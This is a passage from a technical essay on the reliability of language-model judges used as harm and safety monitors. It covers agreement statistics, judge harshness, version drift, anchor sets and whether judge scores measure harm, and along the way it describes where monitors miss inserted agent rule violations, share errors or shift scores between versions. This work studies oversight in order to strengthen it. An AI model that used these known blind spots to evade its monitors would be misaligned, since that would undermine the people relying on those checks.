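They agree on 960 transcripts, or 96%. But two judges who each flagged 3% of transcripts at random would agree on 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.18% of them. Kappa is therefore

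(0.96 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.31

Almost all of the agreement is on transcripts that neither judge flags. Between them, the judges flag 50 transcripts, but both flag only 10 of those. Switching from judge A to judge B would replace 20 of the 30 transcripts in the company's review queue with different ones.

If the judges each flagged half of the transcripts and still agreed on 96%, kappa would be 0.92. Kappa therefore depends on how common the label is as well as on how often the judges agree, and a low value doesn't mean that they are guessing. In the example, both judges flag the same 10 transcripts, when chance alone would produce about one shared flag. Publishing the four counts in the table lets readers see how many flags the judges share.

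*MHSafeEval* (2026) had a judge score harm in 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5 and counted a score of 2 or more as harmful. The judge's verdicts matched those of two experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

A large gap between raw agreement and kappa can have causes other than chance agreement. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers that people had compared, and found that raw agreement with those people exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. They attribute the gap to chance agreement. But if the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, and they report about 0.48. Their raw figure excludes the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains much of the gap.

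### Six judges and six languages

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared safety judgments across judge models and wordings in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They work at Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini answer 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 requests involving subjects such as violence and crime. They used Google Translate to translate everything from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six judge models then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe.

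The table shows how consistently each judge answered the safety question across the six languages.

| Judge | Advice: same verdict | Advice: alpha | Violence: same verdict | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | undefined | 85% | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% | 0.29 | 95% | 0.75 |
| Command A | 99% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 0.51 | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.46 | 95% | 0.80 |
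| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.76 |

GPT-4o Mini gave all the advice the same safety verdict in every language, so there was no variation from which to calculate alpha. It had also written the advice it was judging. Its 100% agreement across languages doesn't show that it can recognise unsafe advice, since any judge that always gave the same verdict would also score 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict most often but had the highest alpha, because it used both labels often enough for its agreement to be informative.

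Different judges agreed much less about advice than about violence. On whether advice was safe, alpha across the six judges was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, slightly worse than chance, even though their verdicts matched 74% to 79% of the time. For violence, alpha was between 0.42 and 0.61. (The published advice figures for French and Farsi are identical for all six questions, which may be a copying error.)

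The figures for advice are low at least partly because Haiku labelled most of the advice unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly accepted it. As with the production run in Apollo Research's study, more precise instructions might settle the disagreement.

The better results for violence may not apply to severity scores. GPT-4o Mini mostly refused requests involving violence or gave standard disclaimers, and it is easier to agree that a refusal is safe than on how bad a violent incident was.

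Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had GPT-4o Mini rewrite each piece of advice in ten ways, such as more formally or more briefly. Across these versions, Haiku's safety verdicts matched 85% of the time, with an alpha of 0.65, and GPT-4o Mini's matched 99% of the time, with an alpha of only 0.13. However, some rewrites made the advice more enthusiastic or more cautious, and a judge could reasonably find cautious advice safer. No one thoroughly checked the translations by hand, either. Gemini 2.5 Flash does look inconsistent in one example, where it called a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked warnings but called the English original safe, although that lacked them too.

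### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

RAND, an American research organisation, has released software for running such tests on any judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The software submits exact duplicates of a text, changes its layout (blank lines, extra spaces or indentation), paraphrases it, or rewrites it so that the correct verdict is reversed. The table gives the share of answers that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

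| Change to the text | Student essays (scored 1–6) | Harmful content (mainly yes/no) | Security misuse (mainly yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact duplicate) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout (range of three tests) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Correct verdict reversed | – | 63% | 50% |

The table gives little support to Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording. On the essays, the judges matched the expected score for only 38% of exact duplicates, so match rates of 35% to 53% after a change in layout don't show that the change made the judges worse. On security misuse, the judges did worse after paraphrasing than after changes in layout. Most tests used about ten texts, so a single text could move a judge's result by about ten percentage points. The percentages also mix reliability with accuracy, because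 a judge that repeated the same wrong answer every time would get a low percentage.

More convincingly, judges matched the expected answer less often on the six-point scale than on yes-or-no questions. More levels give more chances to miss, but many of the misses were small. On exact duplicates of the essays, the four judges' average distance from the expected score ranged from 0.4 to 1.1 points.

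The last row of the table covers whether the verdict changes when it should. Repeated runs can't test this, because a judge that gave every transcript a 3 would pass any test of stability while missing every violation. Dev and colleagues also tested this with agent transcripts, editing 16 of them so that the agent broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, missed five of the violations, and the other three judges missed two each.

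### The length of the scale

Li and colleagues asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items on three scales. The items, 25 from each of six existing benchmarks, covered toxic language, moral choices, factual answers, summaries, chatbot replies and how similar two sentences were. The table compares the average human score with the average model score.

| Scale | Human–model ICC | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
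|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

People and models agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale, but the difference was small and the order changed with the task. For chatbot replies, agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 scale. For toxic language, the task closest to harm scoring, the ICC was 0.862 on the shortest scale and between 0.83 and 0.84 on the other two.

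The result isn't a strong reason to abandon ten-point severity scales. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a rater using the 0 to 5 scale could give a 3.5. The test therefore compared ranges of numbers, not rubrics that describe each of five or ten levels. Describing each level well may matter more than the number of levels.

Li and colleagues also checked whether each model gave equivalent scores on the three scales. With scores converted to a common range, the average ICC was about 0.95 for toxic language but only 0.74 for chatbot replies. The weakest model, Mistral 7B, had an ICC of 0.48 on those replies. The models ran at temperature 1, so some of the disagreement is probably run-to-run variation. Scores from monitors that use different scales still aren't safely interchangeable, particularly if the judgement is subjective.

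Pooling the tasks hid much of the disagreement. On the 0 to 5 scale, the panel of six models had an ICC of 0.944 across all 150 items, but 0.632 on chatbot replies and 0.573 on summaries. The human panel stayed at about 0.9 or above on both. Li and colleagues call this effect of pooling a "reliability illusion". It resembles the invented example above, where varied cases raised the ICC without bringing the judges closer together. A developer who tests a harm judge on privacy, violence and fraud should therefore publish a separate figure for each.

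### What one point does at a threshold

Researchers often report how many scores fall within one point of each other, but this figure can be much higher than the rate of exact agreement. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested whether language models would help with harmful requests. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, scored the harmful guidance in each response from 1 to 5. Llama 3.3 70B then rescored a sample of 140 responses. The two judges gave the same score 63.0% of the time and were within one point 97.8% of the time.

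Whether a one-point difference matters depends on the threshold. Bugaud counted a response as compliant if it scored 3 or more, and also published the results for other thresholds.

| Subject of request | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 23.7% | 14.7% | 1.7% |
| Corruption | 45.3% | 21.7% | 3.3% |
| Surveillance | 88.0% | 85.7% | 56.7% |

Of 300 responses to trafficking requests, 44 scored 3 or more and so counted as compliant, but 39 of those scored exactly 3. Lowering every score by one point would have reduced the number of compliant responses to five, and raising every score by one point would have increased it to 71, even though every score would still have been within one point of the original.

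The two models disagreed about whether a response reached 3 in only about 5% of the sample they both scored, and kappa for that decision was 0.90. Most of their one-point differences must have been elsewhere on the scale, such as between a 1 and a 2, where they didn't affect the decision. This is good evidence that the models agree at a threshold of 3, but not that they would agree at 4, where their scores could fall on opposite sides of the threshold much more often. Anyone who moves the threshold needs to check agreement again.

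The judges agreed less when they rated how strongly a model had refused in the same responses, also on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the same score 41.3% of the time and were within one point 82.6% of the time.

### How consistently nurses triage

Medical researchers have run similar tests on triage nurses. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, gave 30 written cases to 69 nurses in four Swiss hospitals and found an alpha of 0.78. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* reports a weighted kappa of 0.70 between nurses and a physician. It also cites a 1998 study at a Boston hospital in which nurses and a researcher chose the same level for 77% of patients and were one level apart for 22%. Bugaud's two judges, who also used five levels, chose the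 same level less often.

The Manchester Triage System, which uses flowcharts of symptoms to sort patients into five colour-coded levels, has similar figures. *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System* (Souza, Chianca and colleagues, 2018) tested 361 Brazilian nurses on 28 written cases. Kappa between the nurses' levels and the official answers was 0.69. When 153 of the nurses repeated the test, kappa between their first and second answers was 0.70.

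These numbers come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?* combined earlier studies of triage for children and found weighted kappas of 0.81 for the Emergency Severity Index, 0.76 for the Manchester system and only 0.25 for the Australasian scale. Across all the systems, agreement was about the same for real patients (0.71) as for written cases (0.74).

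Many of the underlying studies are weak. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* found ten usable studies of agreement, including one of the Manchester system but none of the Emergency Severity Index. It rated nine of the ten low quality, mostly because it was unclear whether their patients and nurses were typical. *Manchester Triage System*, a review of 27 publications by Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad (2026), still found that reliability varied considerably between settings.

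Judge models often reproduce their own scores almost perfectly but can disagree sharply with one another, as they did about advice. Nurses seem to differ in this respect, since the Brazilian nurses agreed with their own earlier answers about as well as they agreed with the official ones. Shared training may be part of the reason. The Brazilian nurses had all taken the same 12-hour course, and the Swiss nurses had each had three or four hours of training on the index. Companies train their models separately, and a rubric may be the only guidance the models share.

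### Agreeing on the wrong answer

A judge can be consistent because it keeps making the same mistake. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no preference for position should choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, chose one position about 69% of the time. Its agreement with itself on repeated runs was 0.99, the highest in the study, so averaging many runs would not have removed the preference.

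A second judge is a better check, but it can share the first one's mistakes, which is the circularity Apollo Research warned about. Bugaud acknowledges that the two judges behind the kappa of 0.90 could share mistakes, since no human checked either judge's scores.

People can share mistakes too. The Swiss nurses, whose alpha was 0.78, chose the official level for only 59.6% of the cases, although 78% of them were confident in their answers. One case described a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and a fever. The official answer was level 1, the most urgent, but 68 of the 69 nurses chose a less urgent level, so a colleague asked for a second opinion would almost certainly have made the same mistake.

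## Judges that rank alike but score at different levels

Two judges can rank cases in the same order and still disagree about how severe each one is. Suppose judge B always scores two points below judge A, and sessions that score 7 or higher go to a reviewer. A session that A scores 8 would then be reviewed if A were the judge, but not if B were, because B would score it 6.

| Session | Judge A | Judge B | Who flags it |
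|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | Both |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | A only |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | A only |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | Neither |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Neither |

Rank correlation measures how well two sets of scores agree on the order. For n cases without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a case's position in one ranking and its position in the other. Here every d is 0, so ρ is 1, the highest possible value. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the scores themselves, is 2 points.

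A steady difference in harshness like this doesn't change the ranking, but it does change which cases trigger a review. It also distorts reporting, because a chart based on A's scores would show three times as many serious cases as one based on B's. The ranking is reliable only if one judge scores every case. If B scored session 2 and A scored session 3, a combined list would put the two sessions in the wrong order.

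### Sixteen judges of coding agents

Apollo Research used both measures to compare 16 models with its reference labels for the 2,904 agent sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 ordered the sessions best, with a rank correlation of 0.90. GPT-5.5's scores were closest to the level of the labels, with a mean absolute error of 0.90 points, which is enough to move a borderline session across a threshold. Small models did worse. Three of them had rank correlations of about 0.7 with their built-in reasoning turned off, and turning it on added 0.06 to 0.09.

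Claude models tended to score low. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored the same sessions higher than other judges did, but their scores were still, on average, at or below the reference labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored high, often treating a violation as a production incident whatever the context, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored moderate and severe violations too low.

Adding a fixed number of points to a judge's scores may not correct them, because a judge can score mild cases too high and severe ones too low. A single judge's mean absolute error also differed by up to about 0.9 points between types of failure. Nearly every judge did relatively well on unwanted deletions, and most did worst on ignored instructions.

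Apollo also tested whether judges made the same mistakes. It subtracted each judge's score from the reference label, then correlated these errors between judges. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had a rank correlation of 0.93, higher than any judge had with the labels. Some of the error correlation may come from the labels, since two judges that are both right about a mislabelled session will appear to share a mistake. Mislabelling would affect the Gemini models as well, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between families.

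Averaging the scores of different models worked better than running one model several times. Repeated runs cancel random variation but not a judge's tendency to score high or low, which a judge with the opposite tendency can offset. The gains over the best single judges were small, though. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 together had a rank correlation of 0.91 and a mean absolute error of 0.85. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92, at a cost of $0.89 per session. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of 3.1 Pro lowered the error to 0.82. Apollo picked these combinations after seeing the results and tested them on the same sessions, so they would probably do a little worse on new ones.

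Because models produced the reference labels, "too low" means only lower than Apollo's pipeline. If the pipeline scores too high, the Claude models may be closer to the truth. The differences between judges don't depend on the labels. Only 45 sessions had a label of 10, so the results provide little evidence about how judges score catastrophes. Apollo also chose the mix of severities when it inserted the failures. Ordinary sessions would probably be harder to rank, because they are mostly harmless and differ less from one another.

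### The question and the prompt

A judge that is harsh on one question may not be harsh on another. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was much harsher than the other judges about the advice, but it labelled 73% of the requests for that advice safe, a share similar to that of most other judges. Gemma 3 27B, which accepted most of the advice, labelled only 13% of the requests safe and put most of the rest in a middle category for requests with both harmless and harmful uses.

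The wording of the judge prompt also affects how harsh the scores are. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and used them to judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the prompt. Some prompts differed only in phrasing, such as "seasoned content safety specialist" in place of "senior AI safety evaluator". The ranking of the six models mostly stayed the same, although models with similar rates often swapped places.

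Zhang then divided the 12 prompts among three judges. GLM-5 found 14.2% of responses harmful, MiniMax M2 found 8.6% and Sonnet 4.6 found 7.9%. GLM-5 had received the four prompts that produced the highest rates in the first test, so its higher rate doesn't show that it was the harshest judge. In the first test, Sonnet averaged about 17% on those four prompts and about 12% on MiniMax's, so it was harsher than either model when given the same wording. A company comparing judges therefore has to give them identical prompts, and should treat a judge with a reworded prompt as a new judge.

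The differences are sometimes small. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences and compared their scores with the average ratings of 15 people per sentence. Across all prompts and scales, a judge's average was typically 0.16 points from the human average on a scale from 1 to 7. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 scored 0.31 points too high on average, probably because a 0 on that scale suggests "neutral". Single sentences are much easier to judge than agent logs, and a model had written these to cover a wide range of toxicity. Even so, most combinations of judge, prompt and scale were off by an average of more than half a point per sentence.

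### Twelve judges of essays

The fullest test of harshness is Sunkavalli's study of 12 judges, which scored school essays rather than harm. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Harsh judges give low scores when grading essays but high scores when rating harm.

On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. The two judges' averages therefore differ by 219 points, more than a fifth of the 1,000-point scale. Their correlations with the human scores don't reveal this difference, because they are nearly the same, at 0.50 for Llama and 0.53 for Sonnet. The correlations for all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

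The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they may be too high or too low, but this doesn't affect the 219-point gap between judges. On four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained people, the two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale or less, while the gap between the highest and lowest of 11 model judges was 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will cover a wider range than two people, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, which allow for this.

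Harshness also seemed to depend on essay quality. On average, judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this is regression to the mean. Essays with the highest human scores include some that the rater overrated, and a second rater will usually score those lower. Sunkavalli checked for this on the English essays by using one trained rater's scores to group them and the other's to measure the judges' errors. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the fourth.

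### Many-facet Rasch measurement

Every judge in the essay study scored every essay, so simple averages show which judges are harsher. When judges score different cases, a high average could mean a harsh judge or more severe cases. Many-facet Rasch measurement is a statistical model that separates the judge's harshness from the severity of the cases, provided enough cases are shared to link the judges. Educational researchers have long used it for human examiners.

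The model treats a scale as a series of steps, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on. For each step it considers the odds that a case gets the higher of the two scores. Applied to harm, it can be written as

log(P_k ÷ P_(k−1)) = θ_n + h_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability of a score of k, θ_n is the severity of case n, h_j is the harshness of judge j, and τ_k is how hard it is to reach k from the score below. Each step has its own τ, so the steps don't have to be equal. Published versions usually subtract the judge's term, because a strict examiner gives low marks.

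In an invented example, a case has θ = 1 and the step from 6 to 7 has τ = 1.5. For a harsh judge with h = 1, the log odds of a 7 rather than a 6 are 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so when it gives one of those two scores, it chooses the 7 about 62% of the time. For a lenient judge with h = −1, the log odds are 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.5, so it chooses the 7 about 18% of the time.

Fitting the model takes four steps:

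1. Collect scores from several judges, with enough shared cases to link them.
2. Fix a zero point, for example by setting the human raters' harshness to 0. Only differences matter, so adding 1 to every judge's harshness and subtracting 1 from every case's severity would change nothing.
3. Have software find the values of θ, h and τ that best account for the observed scores.
4. Calculate the score that the model expects from each judge on each case, and subtract it from the actual score. A large remainder, or residual, marks a score that the judge's general harshness doesn't explain.

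Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the model to hate speech, which is much closer to harm scoring than essays are. They asked nine language models the same ten questions about social media comments that human raters had answered. All nine language models labeled comments hateful more readily than the median human rater did. But the comments ranked in nearly the same order on a scale built from the language models' answers as on one built from the human raters' answers (rank correlation 0.92).

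However, a model's harshness also varied by question. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. The models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech overall, but generally less likely than their other answers predicted to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Subtracting one fixed amount from such a model's scores would leave it too likely to apply the general label and too likely to miss the worst content.

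The essay data had a similar problem. A judge's five marks for one essay were too closely related to fit the model's assumptions, so Sunkavalli used the model only to describe the data and checked every conclusion against the raw averages. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a more flexible alternative. It uses regression to estimate each judge's harshness together with other effects, such as a preference for longer answers, and to show how uncertain each estimate is. Its examples use simulated scores.

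Using model judges' residuals to choose cases for human review may miss cases that people find hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested something close to this with 17 models and eight people who rated 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. The models and the people agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Their agreement about which ratings were difficult, measured by the size of the residuals, was only 0.09. Some cases that are difficult for model judges are therefore easy for people, so sending those to a reviewer is worthwhile.

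### When a judge changes version

Companies regularly replace their models, and a monitor may start using a new version without anyone changing its rubric or threshold. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same Brazilian essays, and scores shifted in all five pairs.

| Version change | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
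| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its results would have fallen by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before. A chart of harm over time could likewise show a false trend if the judge changed partway through. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one online platform, so changes in the platform's software may have caused part of the shifts.

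Newer judges were not consistently stricter, and average scores miss some changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used research proposals to distinguish three kinds of change.

| What changes | How it appears | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Scores rise or fall but the order holds | Adjust the new scores |
| Order | Cases swap places | Rescore old cases or keep the old judge |
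| Resolution | Most cases get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly raised the overall level of the scores. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could correct the difference. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific rationale for each, so a person reading a few rationales might not have noticed that the scores had become useless.

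These changes also affect ranking. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the old judge's top 30% dropped out when the new version made the selection. Some would have dropped out anyway, because rescoring with the same version also changes the list. Zhang and Yang estimate that the new version added 12 percentage points to the turnover for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma. A reviewer who reads only the 50 worst sessions may therefore see a noticeably different set after an update.

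*aipsy-judge* (2026) gives a harm-related example. It describes three versions of a model that scores the psychological safety of chatbots. The first often left out the field that flags a user in crisis. The second fixed this but judged advice too harshly, particularly in conversations where it had detected a crisis. The third partly corrected the harshness.

### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a fixed group of cases with trusted human labels. To correct a judge, software calculates the average difference between the judge's scores and these labels, then subtracts it from the judge's later scores. Sunkavalli tried this using human essay scores as the labels. Without correction, the judges' typical error (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large errors) was 191 points. Ten anchor essays reduced it to 167, and adding more helped only slightly, with 30 reducing it to 162 and 100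 to 160. Stretching or compressing the scale as well as shifting it gave 154, still about 80% of the uncorrected error. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores gave 178.

The effect on decisions was larger. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and looked at Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges.

| Nova Lite's scores | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | All wrong decisions |
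|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Corrected with 100 anchors | 10% | 16% | 26% |

Correcting the scores cut wrongful fails from 56% to 10% of all essays but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. In harm monitoring, a wrongful fail corresponds to a false alarm and a wrongful pass to a missed case. A company that corrects a harsh judge should therefore expect fewer false alarms and more missed cases, and may need to reconsider its threshold.

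Anchors also have to resemble the cases the judge will score. The judges' harshness changed between the Brazilian and English essays, and Sunkavalli flagged five of the 11 judges for the size of the change. Similarly, anchors based on leaked passwords may not correct scores for deleted databases. A company may also have very few real examples to use as anchors at the top of the scale, where an error matters most.

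### Fixed versions and regular rescoring

Keeping the same version avoids the shifts in the table above, but only for as long as the provider offers it. The provider cut off Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the model had scored the English essays. Some online model names also point to whatever version the provider currently runs. A company can keep an exact copy of a model with downloadable weights, though it then gives up any improvements in newer judges.

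Rescoring the anchors regularly can catch an unannounced change. In Sunkavalli's data, comparing old and new scores for 20 essays would have detected each of the four largest version shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift would have taken about 100 essays. Correcting each version with its own 100 anchors reduced the false 133-point decline to nearly zero on average, and in 95% of trials the remaining error was within 13 points.

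*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used anchors for a related problem, determining whether a chatbot's scores fell because the chatbot became worse or because the judge changed. The anchor texts and their human labels stay the same, so only a change in the judge can shift its scores on them. Li had judges score the quality of chatbot answers, then replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new answers, the method detected the change in all 60 trials, but typically about 500 answers after it happened. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only four trials.

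Frequent checks need a statistical test designed for repeated use. If a standard test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, each repeat increases the overall chance of getting one. When Li ran a standard test after every new anchor score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of trials in which nothing had changed. Li's own method limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, and it raised one in about 3% of those trials.

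### Mixed panels

Apollo's results suggest using judges from different companies, but a panel holds fewer independent opinions than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number with

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) r]

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. By the same formula, two Claude judges whose errors correlate at 0.78, the highest figure in Apollo's study, are worth 1.1.

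Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member (71.8%). On a second set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, well below its best member's 84.2%. Apollo's panels did better than their members, perhaps because they combined two or three strong judges while Kohli gave nine judges equal votes. Apollo also averaged scores instead of counting votes, which lets a high score and a low score partly cancel.

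Averaging can't remove harshness that all the judges share. All nine models in the hate speech study flagged more readily than the median person, so any average of them would too. Sunkavalli tested repeated calls to one judge but not mixed panels, although the published averages show roughly how a panel would score. Eleven of the 12 judges scored below the human reference, and the average of all 12 was about 88 points below it. That average was closer to the reference than Sonnet 4.6 was, but six of the judges were closer on their own, and the panel would still need anchors to correct its level.

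## Whether the score measures harm

Judges' scores can be consistent and corrected for harshness but still not measure harm. If the scores depend on how alarming a transcript sounds, a rude chatbot will score higher than a polite one that persuades a user not to take insulin. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting and using a score as intended, in this case as a measure of harm.

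Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two American measurement theorists, treated validity as a question about the inferences drawn from scores. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane argues that researchers validate a proposed interpretation or use of a score, not the test itself. Whoever proposes the use should write out the claims that lead from the score to the decision, then collect evidence for each. More ambitious claims need more evidence. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide for medical educators, recommends concentrating on the most questionable of these claims.

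On this view, calling a judge valid is incomplete without saying how its scores will be used. A reviewer who reads the 50 highest-scoring sessions needs evidence that the judge ranks the worst cases near the top. If a company leaves all low-scoring sessions unread, it needs evidence that few of them contain serious harm, which is harder to get because nobody reads them.

Some theorists think this view makes the word "validity" cover too much. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, separates what a score means from whether a use of it is justified. Evidence that a score measures harm doesn't settle whether a company should suspend a user's account over it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) explains the psychologist Denny Borsboom's narrower requirement that a real property has to cause the score.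 That suggests testing whether a judge's score rises when someone edits a transcript to make the harm worse and keeps everything else the same.

### The usual argument for a judge

Published support for a harm judge mostly comes from comparing it with people. Written out in Kane's way, the argument has four premises:

1. Experts agree on how severe the harm in a case is.
2. The judge agrees with the experts on a sample of cases.
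3. The sample resembles the cases the judge will score in use, including the gravest ones.
4. The experts' ratings track the harm that actually happens.

Researchers usually test only the agreement between judge and experts. According to *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026), guides to using language models in social science all prescribe comparing the model's labels with human ones, reporting an agreement statistic and declaring the model validated. The review *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) lists eight measurement tasks in six papers for which the researchers reported no validation.

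### Whether experts agree on severity

Experts can agree well when the question is narrow. Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, had two people answer seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 chatbot replies to messages written as if by users with psychosis. The questions included whether the reply validated the user's delusion and whether it failed to suggest professional help. Agreement between the two raters was high, with a kappa of 0.80. Psychologists and psychiatrists had helped write the questions, and the team had rewritten those that raters disagreed about in practice cases.

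Raters agree less when the question is broad. Two reviewers rated severity on five levels in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's pilot, and their agreement was only 0.31. The two counselling experts in *MHSafeEval* judged only whether a dialogue was harmful, but the percentages in the paper imply that one said yes to 82 of 91 dialogues and the other to 67 of 90.

If experts' ratings differ only because of random slips, the average of several experts is a better reference label than any one of them, and a judge could match that average more closely than the experts match each other. Averaging doesn't help if the experts have good reasons to differ. For example, if the rubric doesn't say whether to score actual or potential harm, one expert may give a lucky escape a 3 and another a 7, and neither would consider the average of 5 correct.

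### Cases with several defensible scores

Even a single expert may consider more than one score reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish forced choices, where a rater must pick one answer, from response sets, where the rater marks every reasonable answer. If two experts both consider 6 and 7 reasonable scores for a case, but one picks 6 and the other picks 7, their forced choices show a disagreement that doesn't exist.

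Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't reliably work out the response sets from forced choices unless the options already cover every combination, for example "yes", "no" and "either is reasonable".

They then compared five judges on the toxicity of online comments. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often two of the judges matched the human raters' decisions on whether to suppress a comment, under five versions of that assumption.

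| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The usual measure, agreement with the majority's forced choice, selects Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every row. Guerdan and colleagues emphasise that this is the wrong choice at 30%, where Sonnet does about 34% worse than Mistral Small. But Mistral Small appears to have called nearly every comment toxic, so it looks perfect once the assumption makes nearly every comment count as toxic. The study therefore shows that the choice between the two models can depend on a question that nobody asked the raters, but it doesn't show that Mistral Small is the better judge.

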